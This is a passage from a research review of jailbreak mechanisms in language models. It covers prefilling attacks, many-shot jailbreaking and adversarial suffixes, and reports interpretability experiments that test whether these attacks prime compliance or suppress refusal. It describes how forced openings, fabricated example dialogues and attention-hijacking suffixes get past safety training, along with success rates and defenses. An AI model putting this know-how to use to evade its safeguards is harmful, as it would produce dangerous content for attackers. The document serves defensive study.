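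Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, tested whether safety training helps against prefilling by comparing Vicuna-13B with Wizard-Vicuna-13B, which they treat as its counterpart without safety training. They found no benefit at any number of forced tokens they tried. This is only one pair of models, and their other results suggest that stronger safety training does help. With six forced tokens, Vicuna-13B answered 91.3% of harmful requests, as scored by a judge model, while Llama-2-7B answered 27.1% and Llama-2-13B answered 17.7%.

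The measured success rate depends heavily on the scoring method, because forced words can prevent the usual apology without producing a harmful answer. For Llama-3.1-8B in the same test, the rate was 73.1% when every reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 22.9% when the judge model scored the replies.

Struppek and colleagues ran a much larger study, published in February 2026. It covered 50 open-weight models from six providers and 23 kinds of opening, with five wordings of each. The main test set had 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as successful only if two judge models both rated the reply as substantial help. The judges did not see the forced words.

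The main comparison covered six large models that were recent at the time. The best single kind of opening succeeded on 74% of requests in GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% in Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and the instruct version of Qwen3-Next. Trying all 23 kinds succeeded on nearly every request in every model except the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, where it succeeded on 75%. The GPT-OSS figures come from forcing the start of the final reply. When Struppek and colleagues forced the start of the model's reasoning instead, trying every kind of opening succeeded on 25% of requests. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones in the same family.

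The study also includes base models, which allows a version of the base-model test. The table compares Qwen3 base and instruct models. For the instruct models, the forced words come after the reasoning stage. Each figure is the share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of five tries. The figures use the best kind of forced opening or the best group of five ordinary tries.

| Model size | Base, no forced words | Base, forced words | Instruct, no forced words | Instruct, forced words |
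|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 62.0% | 82.7% | 39.7% | 77.1% |
| 1.7B | 64.8% | 89.4% | 22.9% | 85.5% |
| 4B | 48.6% | 89.4% | 8.4% | 83.2% |
| 8B | 42.5% | 93.3% | 7.3% | 88.8% |

In the 8B models, forcing the first words shrinks the gap between the base and instruct models from about 35 percentage points to less than 5. The priming account predicts this, since the instruct model then behaves much like a model with no refusals to suppress. The rise in the base models is weaker evidence than it looks. A base model often fails to answer because nothing in the text indicates that an answer comes next, and a forced opening fixes that whether or not the request is harmful.

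### Seeding an answer through the prompt

An attacker who can't write into the model's turn can still show it examples. In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, filled prompts with made-up dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and put the real request at the end. Claude 2.0 resisted completely after five examples and gave in consistently after 256, on tasks ranging from insulting users to writing violent and deceitful content. With $n$ examples, the average negative log-probability of a harmful response followed a power law:

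$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful response})] = C n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

With the invented parameters $C = 10$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, one example gives a value of 10, or a probability of about 0.005%. Sixteen examples give 2.5, or about 8%, and 256 give 0.625, or about 54%. Doubling $C$ to 20 makes the attack much harder at first, but an attacker can get back to 54% by using four times as many examples.

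Similarly, Anil and colleagues found that further training, whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, raised $C$ but left $\alpha$ about the same, even when the training data included many-shot attacks. Safety training therefore made harmful answers less likely at the outset without slowing the model's learning from the examples. Learning from examples on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, also followed power laws. The researchers took this as some evidence of a shared mechanism, although quite different processes can produce a power law.

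The attack failed on requests about deception when every example came from the discrimination category, but examples from all the categories except deception worked as well as deception examples did. The model was therefore not simply copying the content of the examples. It seems to have been continuing the pattern of an assistant who answers anything, which is a looser kind of priming than supplying the first words of a particular answer.

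*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible explanation by modeling learning from examples as Bayesian updating. On that view, the model starts with a prior probability for each behavior, and the examples are evidence about which behavior the text calls for. If safety training only lowered the prior for harmful answers, enough examples would still outweigh it, which roughly matches a higher $C$ and an unchanged $\alpha$.

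Later work suggests that many-shot jailbreaking relies less purely on priming than prefilling does. The examples come before the request, so attention can carry information from them into the model's representation of the request. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the activation at the last token of a fixed harmful request in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They plotted it on two axes computed from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. As the number of examples rose from 1 to 16, the activation moved steadily from the harmful region to the harmless one.

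Depending on whether those axes track harm or refusal, the examples either make the request look harmless to the model or suppress refusal. We can't tell which from this measurement, because the harmful prompts used to define the axes are also the kind that models refuse. In both cases something has changed before the reply begins, which the priming account doesn't require. But the plot only shows a correlation, so the drift could be a side effect of the examples that has little to do with why the model complies.

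Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as temporary harmful fine-tuning that occurs while the model processes the prompt. They define the shifted activation as the result of a training step on the examples, and then derive the direction of that step. This is a useful way to picture the drift, but it doesn't establish that the model computes such a step.

### Why both accounts predict success

A forced opening gives the model text to continue and skips the position where it would have begun a refusal. Supporters of the priming account attribute the attack's success to the supplied text, while supporters of the suppression account can argue that the attack works by disabling refusal at the one place where refusal is strong. Struppek and colleagues use both ideas, explaining that the forced words prime the model toward compliance and make refusal tokens less likely.

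Success rates don't settle the matter. Struppek and colleagues also tested publicly available models whose makers had edited the weights to remove refusals, using a technique related to deleting the refusal direction. With no forced words and five tries per request, the edited GPT-OSS-120B answered 98.3% of the requests and the edited reasoning version of Qwen3-Next answered 78.2%. The unedited models reached at least 99% and 75% when the attacker could try every kind of opening. The GPT-OSS result suggests that Reblitz-Richardson may have failed to find a usable refusal direction in the smaller GPT-OSS-20B because the search missed it, not because none exists.

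Shallow alignment makes the accounts harder to separate, because it is unclear how strong the refusal signal would normally be in the middle of a harmful answer. A well-trained model almost never gets that far without an attack. If the signal is always weak at that point, the forced words haven't weakened it, and raising it to its level at the start of a reply would add refusal that the attack had not removed.

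The wording of the opening matters a great deal, which is some evidence that forcing it does more than skip the position where a refusal usually starts. Across six large models, Struppek and colleagues found that generic agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average, agreement that named the topic on 47.1%, and the best kind of opening on 73.7%. Openings with scrambled or broken-up text generally did badly. However, a more specific opening might also suppress refusal more strongly, and a bare phrase of agreement makes it easy for the model to refuse in the next sentence.

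Lyu and colleagues took a written refusal, cut it off at a random point, added the beginning of a harmful answer and let the model continue. On a version of Llama-2-7B's chat model with extra refusal training, this succeeded on 76.6% of requests with 25 harmful tokens and 85.8% with 100. Placing the same number of harmful tokens at the start of the reply gave 75.3% and 84.3%. An attack therefore doesn't need to skip the opening of a refusal, which counts against the simplest version of the suppression account. The harmful words may still lower the refusal signal wherever they appear.

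Xue and colleagues found something similar when they tested a defense that places examples in the prompt. Vicuna-13B answered 91.3% of harmful requests when the first six tokens of its answer were forced, and 86.0% when the prompt also contained examples of plain refusals. When the examples instead agreed at first and then refused, the rate fell to 6.3%. Examples of how to start a refusal help little once the start of the answer is fixed, but the model can still follow examples of changing course. However, the method barely helped Mistral-7B, and it made many of the models refuse harmless requests.

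In several reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, forcing the first words of the reasoning led to harmful content in the reasoning, but the model often refused in its final reply. In those cases, the attack can't have disabled refusal permanently. Either the model stopped continuing the forced text when the final reply began, or its refusal signal recovered at that point.

A sharper test keeps the forced words in place, so the model still skips the position where it usually refuses, but blocks later tokens from attending to those words. Kwon ran this test using attention knockout on both an instruct model and its base model.

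## Cutting attention to the forced words

Kwon, an independent researcher, published the knockout experiment in July 2026, along with two other ways of restoring refusal during a prefill attack. The other two partly worked, but either account can explain why.

All three interventions used the instruct version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, mostly with 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. The forced opening was a short agreeable phrase.

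### The harm reading before the reply

Attention can't reach later positions, so the activation at the end of the prompt is identical with and without a prefill. As Kwon acknowledges, finding the harm representation intact there is therefore expected. The necessary measurement was how strongly the model represented harm to begin with, particularly in the requests it went on to answer.

Kwon trained a probe on the last token of the prompt to separate AdvBench requests from ordinary instructions. The probe gives each request a score between 0 and 1.

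| Model | Refusal, no attack | Refusal, prefilling | Mean score, harmful requests answered under attack | Mean score, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 | 0.048 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 | 0.044 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% | 0.907 | 0.122 |

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, refused requests averaged 0.966, about the same as the answered ones. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because the two groups contain nearly the same requests. Each model refused at most 5 requests in 100 under the attack, so Kwon used the harmful requests from the run without an attack as the refused group.

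The probe seems to respond to more than alarming words. Its score averaged 0.983 on AdvBench requests that contained a word from a fixed list of such terms, and 0.982 on those that didn't. It averaged 0.21 on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

These models answered requests they had represented as harmful. A monitor that reads the end of the prompt would be immune to prefilling. The harm representation should survive whether jailbreaks prime the answer or suppress refusal, so telling the two accounts apart requires intervening on the reply.

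### Adding the harm direction to the reply

Kwon added the harm direction that the probe had learned to the residual stream at layer 12, over the forced words and the tokens after them. Refusal rose to 48%. With 24 random vectors of the same length, perpendicular to the harm direction, refusal averaged 14% but ranged from 0% to 60%, so at least one random vector raised refusal more than the harm direction did. At layer 8, refusal was 33% with the harm direction and averaged 16% with random vectors.

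The difference held up when Kwon computed the direction from one set of requests and tested it on another. The model refused 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random vectors. The effect was also fairly selective. Adding the harm direction at layer 12 made the model refuse 12% of harmless requests under the same attack. Adding it at every position, including the request itself, raised that to 40%.

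Adding the direction early in the reply produced nearly all of the effect. Kwon varied where to add it within a 22-position window, made up of the forced words and the next 18 tokens. Refusal was 42% with the direction added over the first half and 41% with it added over the whole window. Adding it over the second half produced only 6% refusal, even at double strength, and adding it at the position where the model takes over produced 9%.

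A further check found that the effect depended on the forced words, though the model's own tokens strengthened it. When Kwon added the direction only to tokens the model had written, refusal stayed at 3% or below. Adding it to the forced words and the position where the model takes over raised refusal to 10%, and extending it across the early generated tokens raised refusal to 57%.

The length of the forced opening also mattered. The same push brought refusal to 86% when the opening was a single agreeable word, but to no more than 12% when it was a long phrase promising detailed steps. This result fits both accounts, because a longer opening might make the model more inclined to continue or might suppress refusal more strongly.

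So does the main result. Kwon set the strength of the push relative to the typical size of the activations, not to the signal's level without an attack. In the toy calculation, this is like adding an arbitrary amount to the pull to refuse, which stops both a primed model and a suppressed one. The result shows that the model can still refuse while reading the forced words, but not whether those words had weakened its refusal.

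### Giving the model its own refusing state

Kwon also replaced the model's state altogether with an average taken from either harmful or harmless requests. Both averages restored refusal equally well, so Kwon discarded the result as evidence about harm. Both came from the end of a prompt, where a model is about to begin its reply. Putting either one in place of the forced opening breaks the continuation, and the model then treats the harmful request as it normally would.

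The replacement experiment was a gentler edit that added the average difference between a refusing run and an attacked run:

$$d = \bar{s}_{\text{no attack}} - \bar{s}_{\text{attack}}.$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average activation over the early tokens the model writes. Kwon computed $d$ from 260 requests and added it during attacks on 100 others. Refusal rose from about 0% to 74%, while a random vector of the same length left it at 0%. In Phi-3-mini the figures were 69% and 2%. Refusal of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%.

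Adding $d$ comes much closer to the restoration test, because it moves the average attacked state back to where it would have been without the attack. Refusal then returned, as the suppression account predicts.

But the model is several words into an apology in one set of runs and several words into a harmful answer in the other. The vector $d$ contains everything that differs between them, including the model's representation of which kind of text it is writing. Adding $d$ may therefore make the model continue as if it had already started refusing, which would be priming it to refuse.

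Kwon raises a similar objection to a later experiment, which brought refusal to 47% by injecting the same kind of average difference into another part of the network. Such an injection shows what the activations encode, but not what the model was computing during the attack. The 74% result is good evidence that the early state of the reply controls the outcome, but not that the attack works by suppression.

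### Blocking attention to the forced words

Attention knockout comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), a study of how models retrieve facts. The method tests where information travels in a model, not where the model stores it. Kwon used it to check whether the model keeps drawing on the forced words after it takes over writing the reply.

An attention head gives each earlier position $j$ a score $s_j$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

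$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}.$$

Kwon added $\ln(1-\lambda)$ to the attention scores of the forced words. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives those words zero weight, and the other weights increase so that the total stays at 1. Kwon applied this change to every head in every layer for roughly the first nine tokens the model wrote.

The forced words normally received only about 8% of the attention from these tokens. A few other tokens, such as the marker that opens the text, receive far more, so cutting attention to a random stretch of the prompt could disturb the model much more than the knockout does. For each request, Kwon therefore chose as a control the same number of prompt tokens as in the forced opening, with nearly the same total attention.

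| What the knockout blocked | Refusal | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 51% |
| Forced words, early in the reply | 24% | 18% |
| Forced words, throughout the reply | 29% | 3% |
| Forced words, late in the reply | 4% | 53% |
| Forced words, early, at half strength ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 3% | 49% |
| Equal attention to other tokens, early | 1% | 50% |

The gain over the control was 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 12 to 30). In Phi-3-mini, the early knockout raised refusal from 1% to 25%, compared with 1% for the control. Kwon wrote down the hypothesis and the result that would refute it before running the experiment.

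The effect on refusal was modest, since about three quarters of the replies still didn't refuse. But harmful content fell much further than refusal rose. When Kwon blocked attention to the forced words throughout the reply, at least 68% of replies neither refused nor contained harmful content, according to the automatic rule that produced these figures. If the forced words had been holding back a refusal that was otherwise ready to appear, most of these replies should have become refusals.

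The early knockout might leave part of the effect in place for at least two reasons. The knockout can't change the first free token, and later tokens can still attend to it. The rest of the network may also compensate. In experiments on factual recall, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer increases the effect of another. Kwon cut every layer, so no layer could compensate by attending to the forced words, but attention to other positions might still have compensated.

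### The same cut in a base model

Refusal came back in some replies, so a defender of the suppression account could argue that the forced words had been suppressing it through attention. To test this, Kwon repeated the knockout on base models, which have had no refusal training. These models didn't refuse, so Kwon measured harmful content.

| Model | Nothing blocked | Forced words blocked early | Equal attention blocked elsewhere | Relative fall |
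|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 51% | 18% | 50% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | 64% | 25% | 64% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 68% | 30% | 66% | 56% |

Harmful content fell by about the same proportion in the 1.5B base model as in the instruct model. Blocking attention late in the reply made almost no difference in either base model, so the timing of the effect also matched.

This is the best evidence so far for the priming account. The base model's harmful answer depended on the forced words even though there was little refusal for them to suppress, so ordinary continuation is enough to explain the dependence. If the forced words acted largely by suppressing refusal in the instruct model, cutting attention to them should have removed considerably more harmful content there than in the base model. The difference was only four percentage points, well within the uncertainty for samples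 of about 100 requests.

The comparison is open to some doubt because the instruct model received the request inside a chat template, while the base model received it as plain text. Cutting attention to the forced words could therefore affect the two models differently and still produce similar totals. Kwon's coherence check measures repeated tokens, so it would miss a fluent reply that had drifted off topic. Such drift would still mean that the harmful answer depended on the forced words, but it would make the result less specific to jailbreaks, since any text might get worse if the model could no longer attend to how it began.

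A more serious gap is that the knockout leaves the first token untouched. It tests whether the forced words sustain an answer once the model has begun writing, but not what made the model start answering. The forced words could suppress refusal as the model takes over and then act only as text to continue. The experiment therefore rules out suppression as the main thing that keeps the answer going, but suppression may still help start it.

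### The part that safety training adds

Kwon also looked for a difference between the base and instruct models in the probabilities of individual tokens. Blocking the forced words makes the compliant continuation less likely, and the lost probability has to go to other tokens. The measure is the share that goes to words that open a refusal:

$$\text{concentration} = \frac{\Delta p_{\text{refuse}}}{-\Delta p_{\text{comply}}}.$$

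The ratio of the refusal words' gain to the compliant continuation's loss was 0.24 in the instruct model and 0.03 in the base model. This eightfold difference overstates the gap, because the compliant continuation lost only 5.6 percentage points in the instruct model, compared with 17 in the base model. Refusal words gained about 1.3 points in the instruct model and about 0.5 in the base model.

Safety training must have caused most of that difference, since it is the main way the two models differ. The forced words may have been suppressing a refusal that returns once the model can't attend to them. Or a safety-trained model may refuse by default when nothing else makes a different response much more likely.

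The toy calculation shows how the latter could work. Suppose the knockout lowers the primed model's pull to continue from 6 to 3 and leaves the pull to refuse at 4. The log-odds of compliance fall from 2 to −1, and refusal rises from 12% to 73% with no change in the pull to refuse. Kwon acknowledges that the measurement can't distinguish this fallback from a suppressed refusal that recovers.

Kwon ruled out one possible source of the extra refusal: the MLPs, small networks in each transformer layer that process every position separately. In a further experiment, the blocked attention could affect only the inputs to the MLPs early in the reply, while everything else stayed as it was during the attack. The probability of the compliant continuation fell by 21 percentage points in the instruct model and 25 in the base model, compared with 7 and 5 for matched controls. Less than 1% of the lost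 probability went to refusal words in either model. The MLPs seem to carry the generic pull to continue but not the part that safety training adds.

A different kind of experiment suggests that the refusal mechanism still works after a forced answer. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) asked ten open-weight models whether an attacker had forced the start of their previous reply. None could tell reliably, and in the six models tested with the refusal direction deleted, the limited ability to tell collapsed. Deleting a random direction also removed some of that ability, so the effect isn't unique to the refusal direction. The refusal signal could also have been weak while the model was writing the answer, even if it was available in the next turn.

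### Base models that refuse

The control assumes that a base model has almost no refusal to suppress. Experiments in *base llms refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, contradict Arditi and colleagues' statement that base models don't refuse harmful requests. Three base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. In two of the base models, Qwen1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, deleting the refusal direction removed nearly all of these refusals.

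Modern base models may have learned this from text written by chatbots. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the developers used earlier instruct models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. Kwon's base models were therefore probably trained on a fair amount of text by safety-trained assistants.

If these base models have a refusal mechanism, the forced words might suppress it too, and the fall from 64% to 25% could partly be due to refusal returning. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because when the base model became less likely to comply, almost none of the lost probability went to the words that open a refusal (a concentration of 0.03).

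A cleaner control would use a base model trained on older text, although even that model might refuse. A commenter on the post tested Pythia 12B, an open model trained on a public text collection. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as a user and an assistant, but all of them when the prompt also described the assistant as helpful and polite. A base model can apparently refuse just because a refusal is a plausible continuation of the text, which makes it hard to separate refusal from ordinary continuation.

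### Scoring, scale and a failed replication

Kwon scored refusals by searching for a fixed list of phrases. This method can mistake a compliant answer for a refusal if the answer contains a refusal phrase, and it can miss refusals with unusual wording. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) describes both errors for its own list of 30 phrases.

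The second error did affect Kwon's results. With the harm direction added, many of the replies counted as non-refusals were harmless deflections, so the 48% probably understates the effect. But the base-model comparison doesn't depend on refusal phrases. In the instruct-model experiments, the harmful-content score fell whenever refusals clearly rose, so the phrase list is unlikely to have produced the main findings.

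The size of the models is a bigger problem. Kwon ran the full set of interventions only on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini, and the knockout on base models only within the Qwen2.5 family. No one else has published a replication. About a third of the controls Kwon lists led to a weaker claim, a null result or a retraction, including a failure to remove refusal by disabling single attention heads. This makes the results somewhat more credible, because someone protecting a favorite explanation would probably have reported fewer of these.

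In the instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B, the knockout didn't bring refusal back. The model refused 24% of requests under the attack alone and 20% when the knockout blocked attention to the forced words early in the reply. But harmful content fell from 16% to 0%, compared with 23% under the matched control.

Kwon considers this consistent with priming, reasoning that models will differ in what they do once the continuation breaks. That may be right, but if priming fits whether or not refusal returns, the return of refusal in the smaller models is only weak evidence for it. The fall in harmful content is better evidence, but its timing was less clear than in the smaller models, because blocking the forced words late in the reply also reduced harmful content, from 16% to 4%. The low starting rate left little room to compare the conditions.

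Work on other models suggests that suppression may matter more than Kwon's results imply. Yang and colleagues found that the refusal signal fades over the forced words. They tested whether raising it again stops the attack in four instruct models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. A short forced opening succeeded on 65% to 83% of one set of harmful requests, depending on the model. Raising the refusal signal cut this to less than 4% in every model. They also found that the refusal signal recovered more strongly during attacks that failed.

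In three of the models, 35% to 50% of attacks still succeeded with the same rule applied along random directions, so the effect there was specific to the refusal directions. But in Gemma 4, random directions lowered the success rate to 0.3%, almost as far as the refusal directions did. Without this control, the Gemma 4 result would have looked like some of the strongest evidence for suppression.

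Yang and colleagues also raised the signal well above its normal level. They set the target by taking the higher of the refusal and harm signals measured before the forced words, then multiplying it by 2 in Gemma 4 and by 3 in the other models. In the toy calculation, tripling the primed model's pull to refuse from 4 to 12 gives log-odds of $6 - 12 = -6$, so the model complies about 0.2% of the time even though the attack suppressed nothing.

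## Adversarial suffixes and the model's attention

An adversarial suffix is a machine-optimised string that an attacker adds after a request to make the model comply. It usually reads as gibberish. Most research on suffixes uses greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. Whereas prefilling fixes the first words of the reply, $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, GCG looks for a suffix $s$ that makes the model likely to write those words itself, by raising

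$$P_M(\hat{y}_{1:k} \mid x, s),$$

where $x$ is the harmful request and $\hat{y}_{1:k}$ is an agreeable opening.

The search for an adversarial suffix optimizes only for an agreeable opening to the reply, but researchers who examined models' internals found that successful suffixes also weaken the refusal signal before the reply begins. If a suffix worked only by getting the model to write that opening and continue from it, as under prefilling, it should stop mattering once the opening is in place. The researchers found that forcing an agreeable opening often can't replace the suffix's effect.

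### One suffix and eight attention heads

Arditi and colleagues used their refusal direction to study one adversarial suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran the model on 128 harmful instructions that it normally refused, first with each instruction alone, then with the adversarial suffix, and then with a random suffix of the same length. In each run, they measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the residual stream at the last token of the prompt.

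The similarity was high for the plain instructions and stayed high with random suffixes of the same length. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions. The drop therefore depends on the particular suffix rather than on the added length.

To see how the signal fell, the researchers projected each attention head's output onto the refusal direction and picked the eight heads that contributed most to it on harmful instructions. These heads normally attend to the instruction, but when the prompt included the adversarial suffix, much of their attention moved to the suffix and their contribution to the refusal direction dropped sharply. A head's attention weights sum to one, so any attention the suffix gains must come from the rest of the prompt.

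The researchers observed the two changes together without intervening on either, so this account of how a suffix could suppress refusal is untested. The attention shift may not have caused the fall in the refusal signal, and the fall may not have caused the compliance. The second link is at least plausible, because deleting the same refusal direction makes models comply.

### Cutting the suffix off from the end of the prompt

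In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) intervened on Gemma2-2B's attention, using about 1,200 GCG suffixes and 741 harmful instructions. The suffixes varied widely in universality, which is how well a suffix works on harmful instructions it wasn't optimised for.

The final tokens of the chat template come after the adversarial suffix and before the reply, and the model predicts the first word of its reply at the last of these tokens. When researchers used attention knockout to stop the template tokens from attending to the suffix, nearly all the attacks failed.

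On its own, this result fits both accounts. The knockout removes any influence the suffix has on the opening words or the refusal signal, so an attack that worked only by producing an agreeable opening would also fail. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore repeated the knockout while forcing the model to open agreeably. For most suffixes, the knockout still defeated more than 60% of the attacks.

The toy calculation shows why the second version is more informative. Without an attack, the pull to continue, $c$, is 1 and the pull to refuse, $r$, is 4. Suppose a suffix raises $c$ by 3 and lowers $r$ by 3. The log-odds of compliance are then $c - r = 4 - 1 = 3$, and the model complies about 95% of the time. Cutting off the suffix returns both values to normal, and compliance falls to about 5%. If a forced opening keeps $c$ at 4, the cut restores only $r$, so the log-odds become $4 - 4 = 0$ and the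 model complies half the time.

A suffix that worked only by priming would instead raise $c$ to 7 and leave $r$ at 4. Its log-odds would also be 3, but with the opening forced, $c$ would stay at 7 and the cut would make no difference. The measured result looks much more like the mixed case.

This comparison assumes that the forced opening is as effective as the one the suffix would have produced, which is doubtful for some models. In Kwon's experiments, a short agreeable phrase alone removed nearly all refusals in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so cutting off a suffix there would probably have stopped very few attacks. Specific openings tend to work better than generic agreement, so a specific opening might also have let more of the attacks on Gemma2-2B succeed.

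Even so, the simplest priming explanation fails for most of these suffixes, because the attacks usually failed even with an agreeable opening in place. The suffix must add something else, and much of that effect passes through the template before the reply begins. In the attacks that still succeeded, the forced opening may have been enough alone, or the suffix may have influenced the reply by a route other than the template.

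Knockout tests whether an attack needs a particular path, while activation patching can test whether that path is enough for the attack to work. Ben-Tov and colleagues' patching experiment pointed to the same path through the template.

### The dominance score

The knockout shows that the template tokens need to attend to the suffix, but it doesn't show how much of their content comes from the suffix. Attention weights are a poor guide to this. A head can give a token a large weight and still copy very little from it, because the amount copied also depends on the vector the head reads from that token.

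Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measured what each part of the prompt contributes to the attention output at the end of the template. Let $a_j^h$ be the weight that head $h$ gives to token $j$, $x_j$ the activation at that token, and $W^h$ the matrix that the head applies to whatever it copies. The contribution from a part of the prompt $S$, such as the request or the suffix, is

$$c_S = \sum_{h} \sum_{j \in S} a_j^h \, W^h x_j.$$

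Adding up the contributions of all the parts gives the layer's total attention output, $y$. The dominance score is the share of that total that comes from $S$:

$$D_S = \frac{\langle c_S, y \rangle}{\lVert y \rVert^2}.$$

The shares of all the parts sum to 1. In an invented two-dimensional example, suppose the suffix contributes $(3, -1)$, the request $(0, 1)$ and the template $(0, 1)$. The total is $(3, 1)$, and its squared length is 10. The suffix's share is $(3 \cdot 3 - 1 \cdot 1)/10 = 0.8$, and the request and the template each have a share of 0.1. The request's vector is about a third as long as the suffix's, but its share is only an eighth as large because it is less closely aligned with the total.

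The GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of the other suffixes in the comparison. As the suffix became more dominant, the request contributed less, an effect the researchers call hijacking.

Suffixes that hijacked attention more strongly also tended to be more universal. In Gemma2-2B, the correlation between a suffix's dominance at layer 20 and its universality was 0.55, and the corresponding figure in Qwen2.5 was 0.62. This makes sense because if the suffix supplies most of what attention writes into the template tokens, the model will be in much the same state whatever the user asked for, and a suffix that works on one request will tend to work on others.

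A correlation of 0.55 leaves most of the variation in universality unexplained. A high score means that the suffix largely determines the attention output, but that output may not favor compliance. A suffix could dominate the template tokens and still lead the model to write something incoherent or harmless.

The dominance score describes the end of the prompt, where the model is about to begin its reply. The tokens of the reply can still attend to the request directly. A model could therefore give a relevant answer even if the request contributed little to its state when the reply began.

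### From attention to refusal

A high dominance score doesn't establish that the suffix lowers the refusal signal. The suffix could instead strengthen the model's tendency to answer without changing the refusal signal. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, measured the refusal signal across many suffixes. They ran GCG on four models, 100 times for each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which produced 10,000 suffixes per model. They then analysed how each suffix performed on the 99 requests it wasn't made for, a total of 990,000 combinations per model.

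For every combination, they computed the suffix push, which is how far the suffix lowers the refusal signal:

$$\Delta^{\text{push}} = \langle a^{\text{base}}, v_{\text{refusal}} \rangle - \langle a^{\text{suffix}}, v_{\text{refusal}} \rangle.$$

Here $v_{\text{refusal}}$ is the refusal direction, and $a^{\text{base}}$ and $a^{\text{suffix}}$ are the activations at the end of the instruction without and with the suffix. They also measured how far the suffix moved the activation in directions perpendicular to $v_{\text{refusal}}$, and how strong the refusal signal was for the request alone.

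The table gives the results of a logistic regression that predicts success from all three measurements. Each number is the change in the log-odds of success when one measurement rises by one standard deviation and the others are at their averages.

| Model | Refusal signal of the request alone | Suffix push | Perpendicular shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna-13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
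| Llama-2-7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 |

A suffix that pushed one standard deviation harder had about 37 times the odds of success in Llama-2-7B and about three times the odds in Llama-3.2-1B. The push was the best predictor of success in every model except Vicuna, where the request's refusal signal was a better predictor. The perpendicular shift had a smaller effect than the push in every model, and in two it made success less likely. Similarity in meaning between the original and new requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success, so a suffix doesn't seem to work mainly by suiting a particular topic.

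These numbers match what the suppression account predicts, but they are correlations. Arditi and colleagues chose the refusal direction partly by its effect on the first word of the reply, and GCG chooses suffixes by their effect on the same word. A suffix that makes the reply more likely to open with agreement could therefore register almost automatically as a push away from refusal. At the end of the prompt, lowering the refusal signal and preparing an agreeable opening may be nearly the same change. The knockout with a forced opening is more convincing because the suffix still matters when the opening is held fixed.

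*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* describes how the attention shift could lower the refusal signal. An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention from later tokens than other tokens do. Punctuation and the marker that opens the text are common examples. The paper reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks too. They add to the residual stream along the refusal direction, and these additions accumulate over the layers and lower the refusal signal. Weakening the influence of these sinks reduced attack success by 84% in the best case. This result shows that intervening on attention can change behavior, which is evidence that Arditi and colleagues lacked.

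The suffix has a limited ability to stop the model from recognising the harm. Like a forced opening, it comes after the request, so it leaves the activations at the request's own tokens unchanged and can only change how much of that information reaches later positions. Arditi and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier finding by Zou and colleagues that adversarial suffixes barely alter a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings can be right if harm and refusal have separate directions.

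The suppression account therefore fits GCG suffixes better than unrecognised harm does, although the two accounts differ less than they seem to. If information about the harm stays at the request and never reaches the place where the model starts its reply, the refusal signal will be weak because it lacks that input. A probe that reads the request would then detect the harm, but one that reads the last token of the template might miss it.

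### Weakening the suffix

If hijacking drives these attacks, reducing it should stop them. Ben-Tov and colleagues used this idea to build hijacking suppression, a mitigation that scales down the strongest contributions to the template tokens while the model runs. Attack success fell from 60% to 9%, 16% and 24% on the three models they tested, with small losses on ordinary tasks.

The starting figure of 60% comes from the mix of attack prompts the researchers assembled, so it doesn't indicate how often suffixes succeed in general. The relative reductions are more informative. The mitigation stopped 85%, 73% and 60% of the attacks that had been succeeding.

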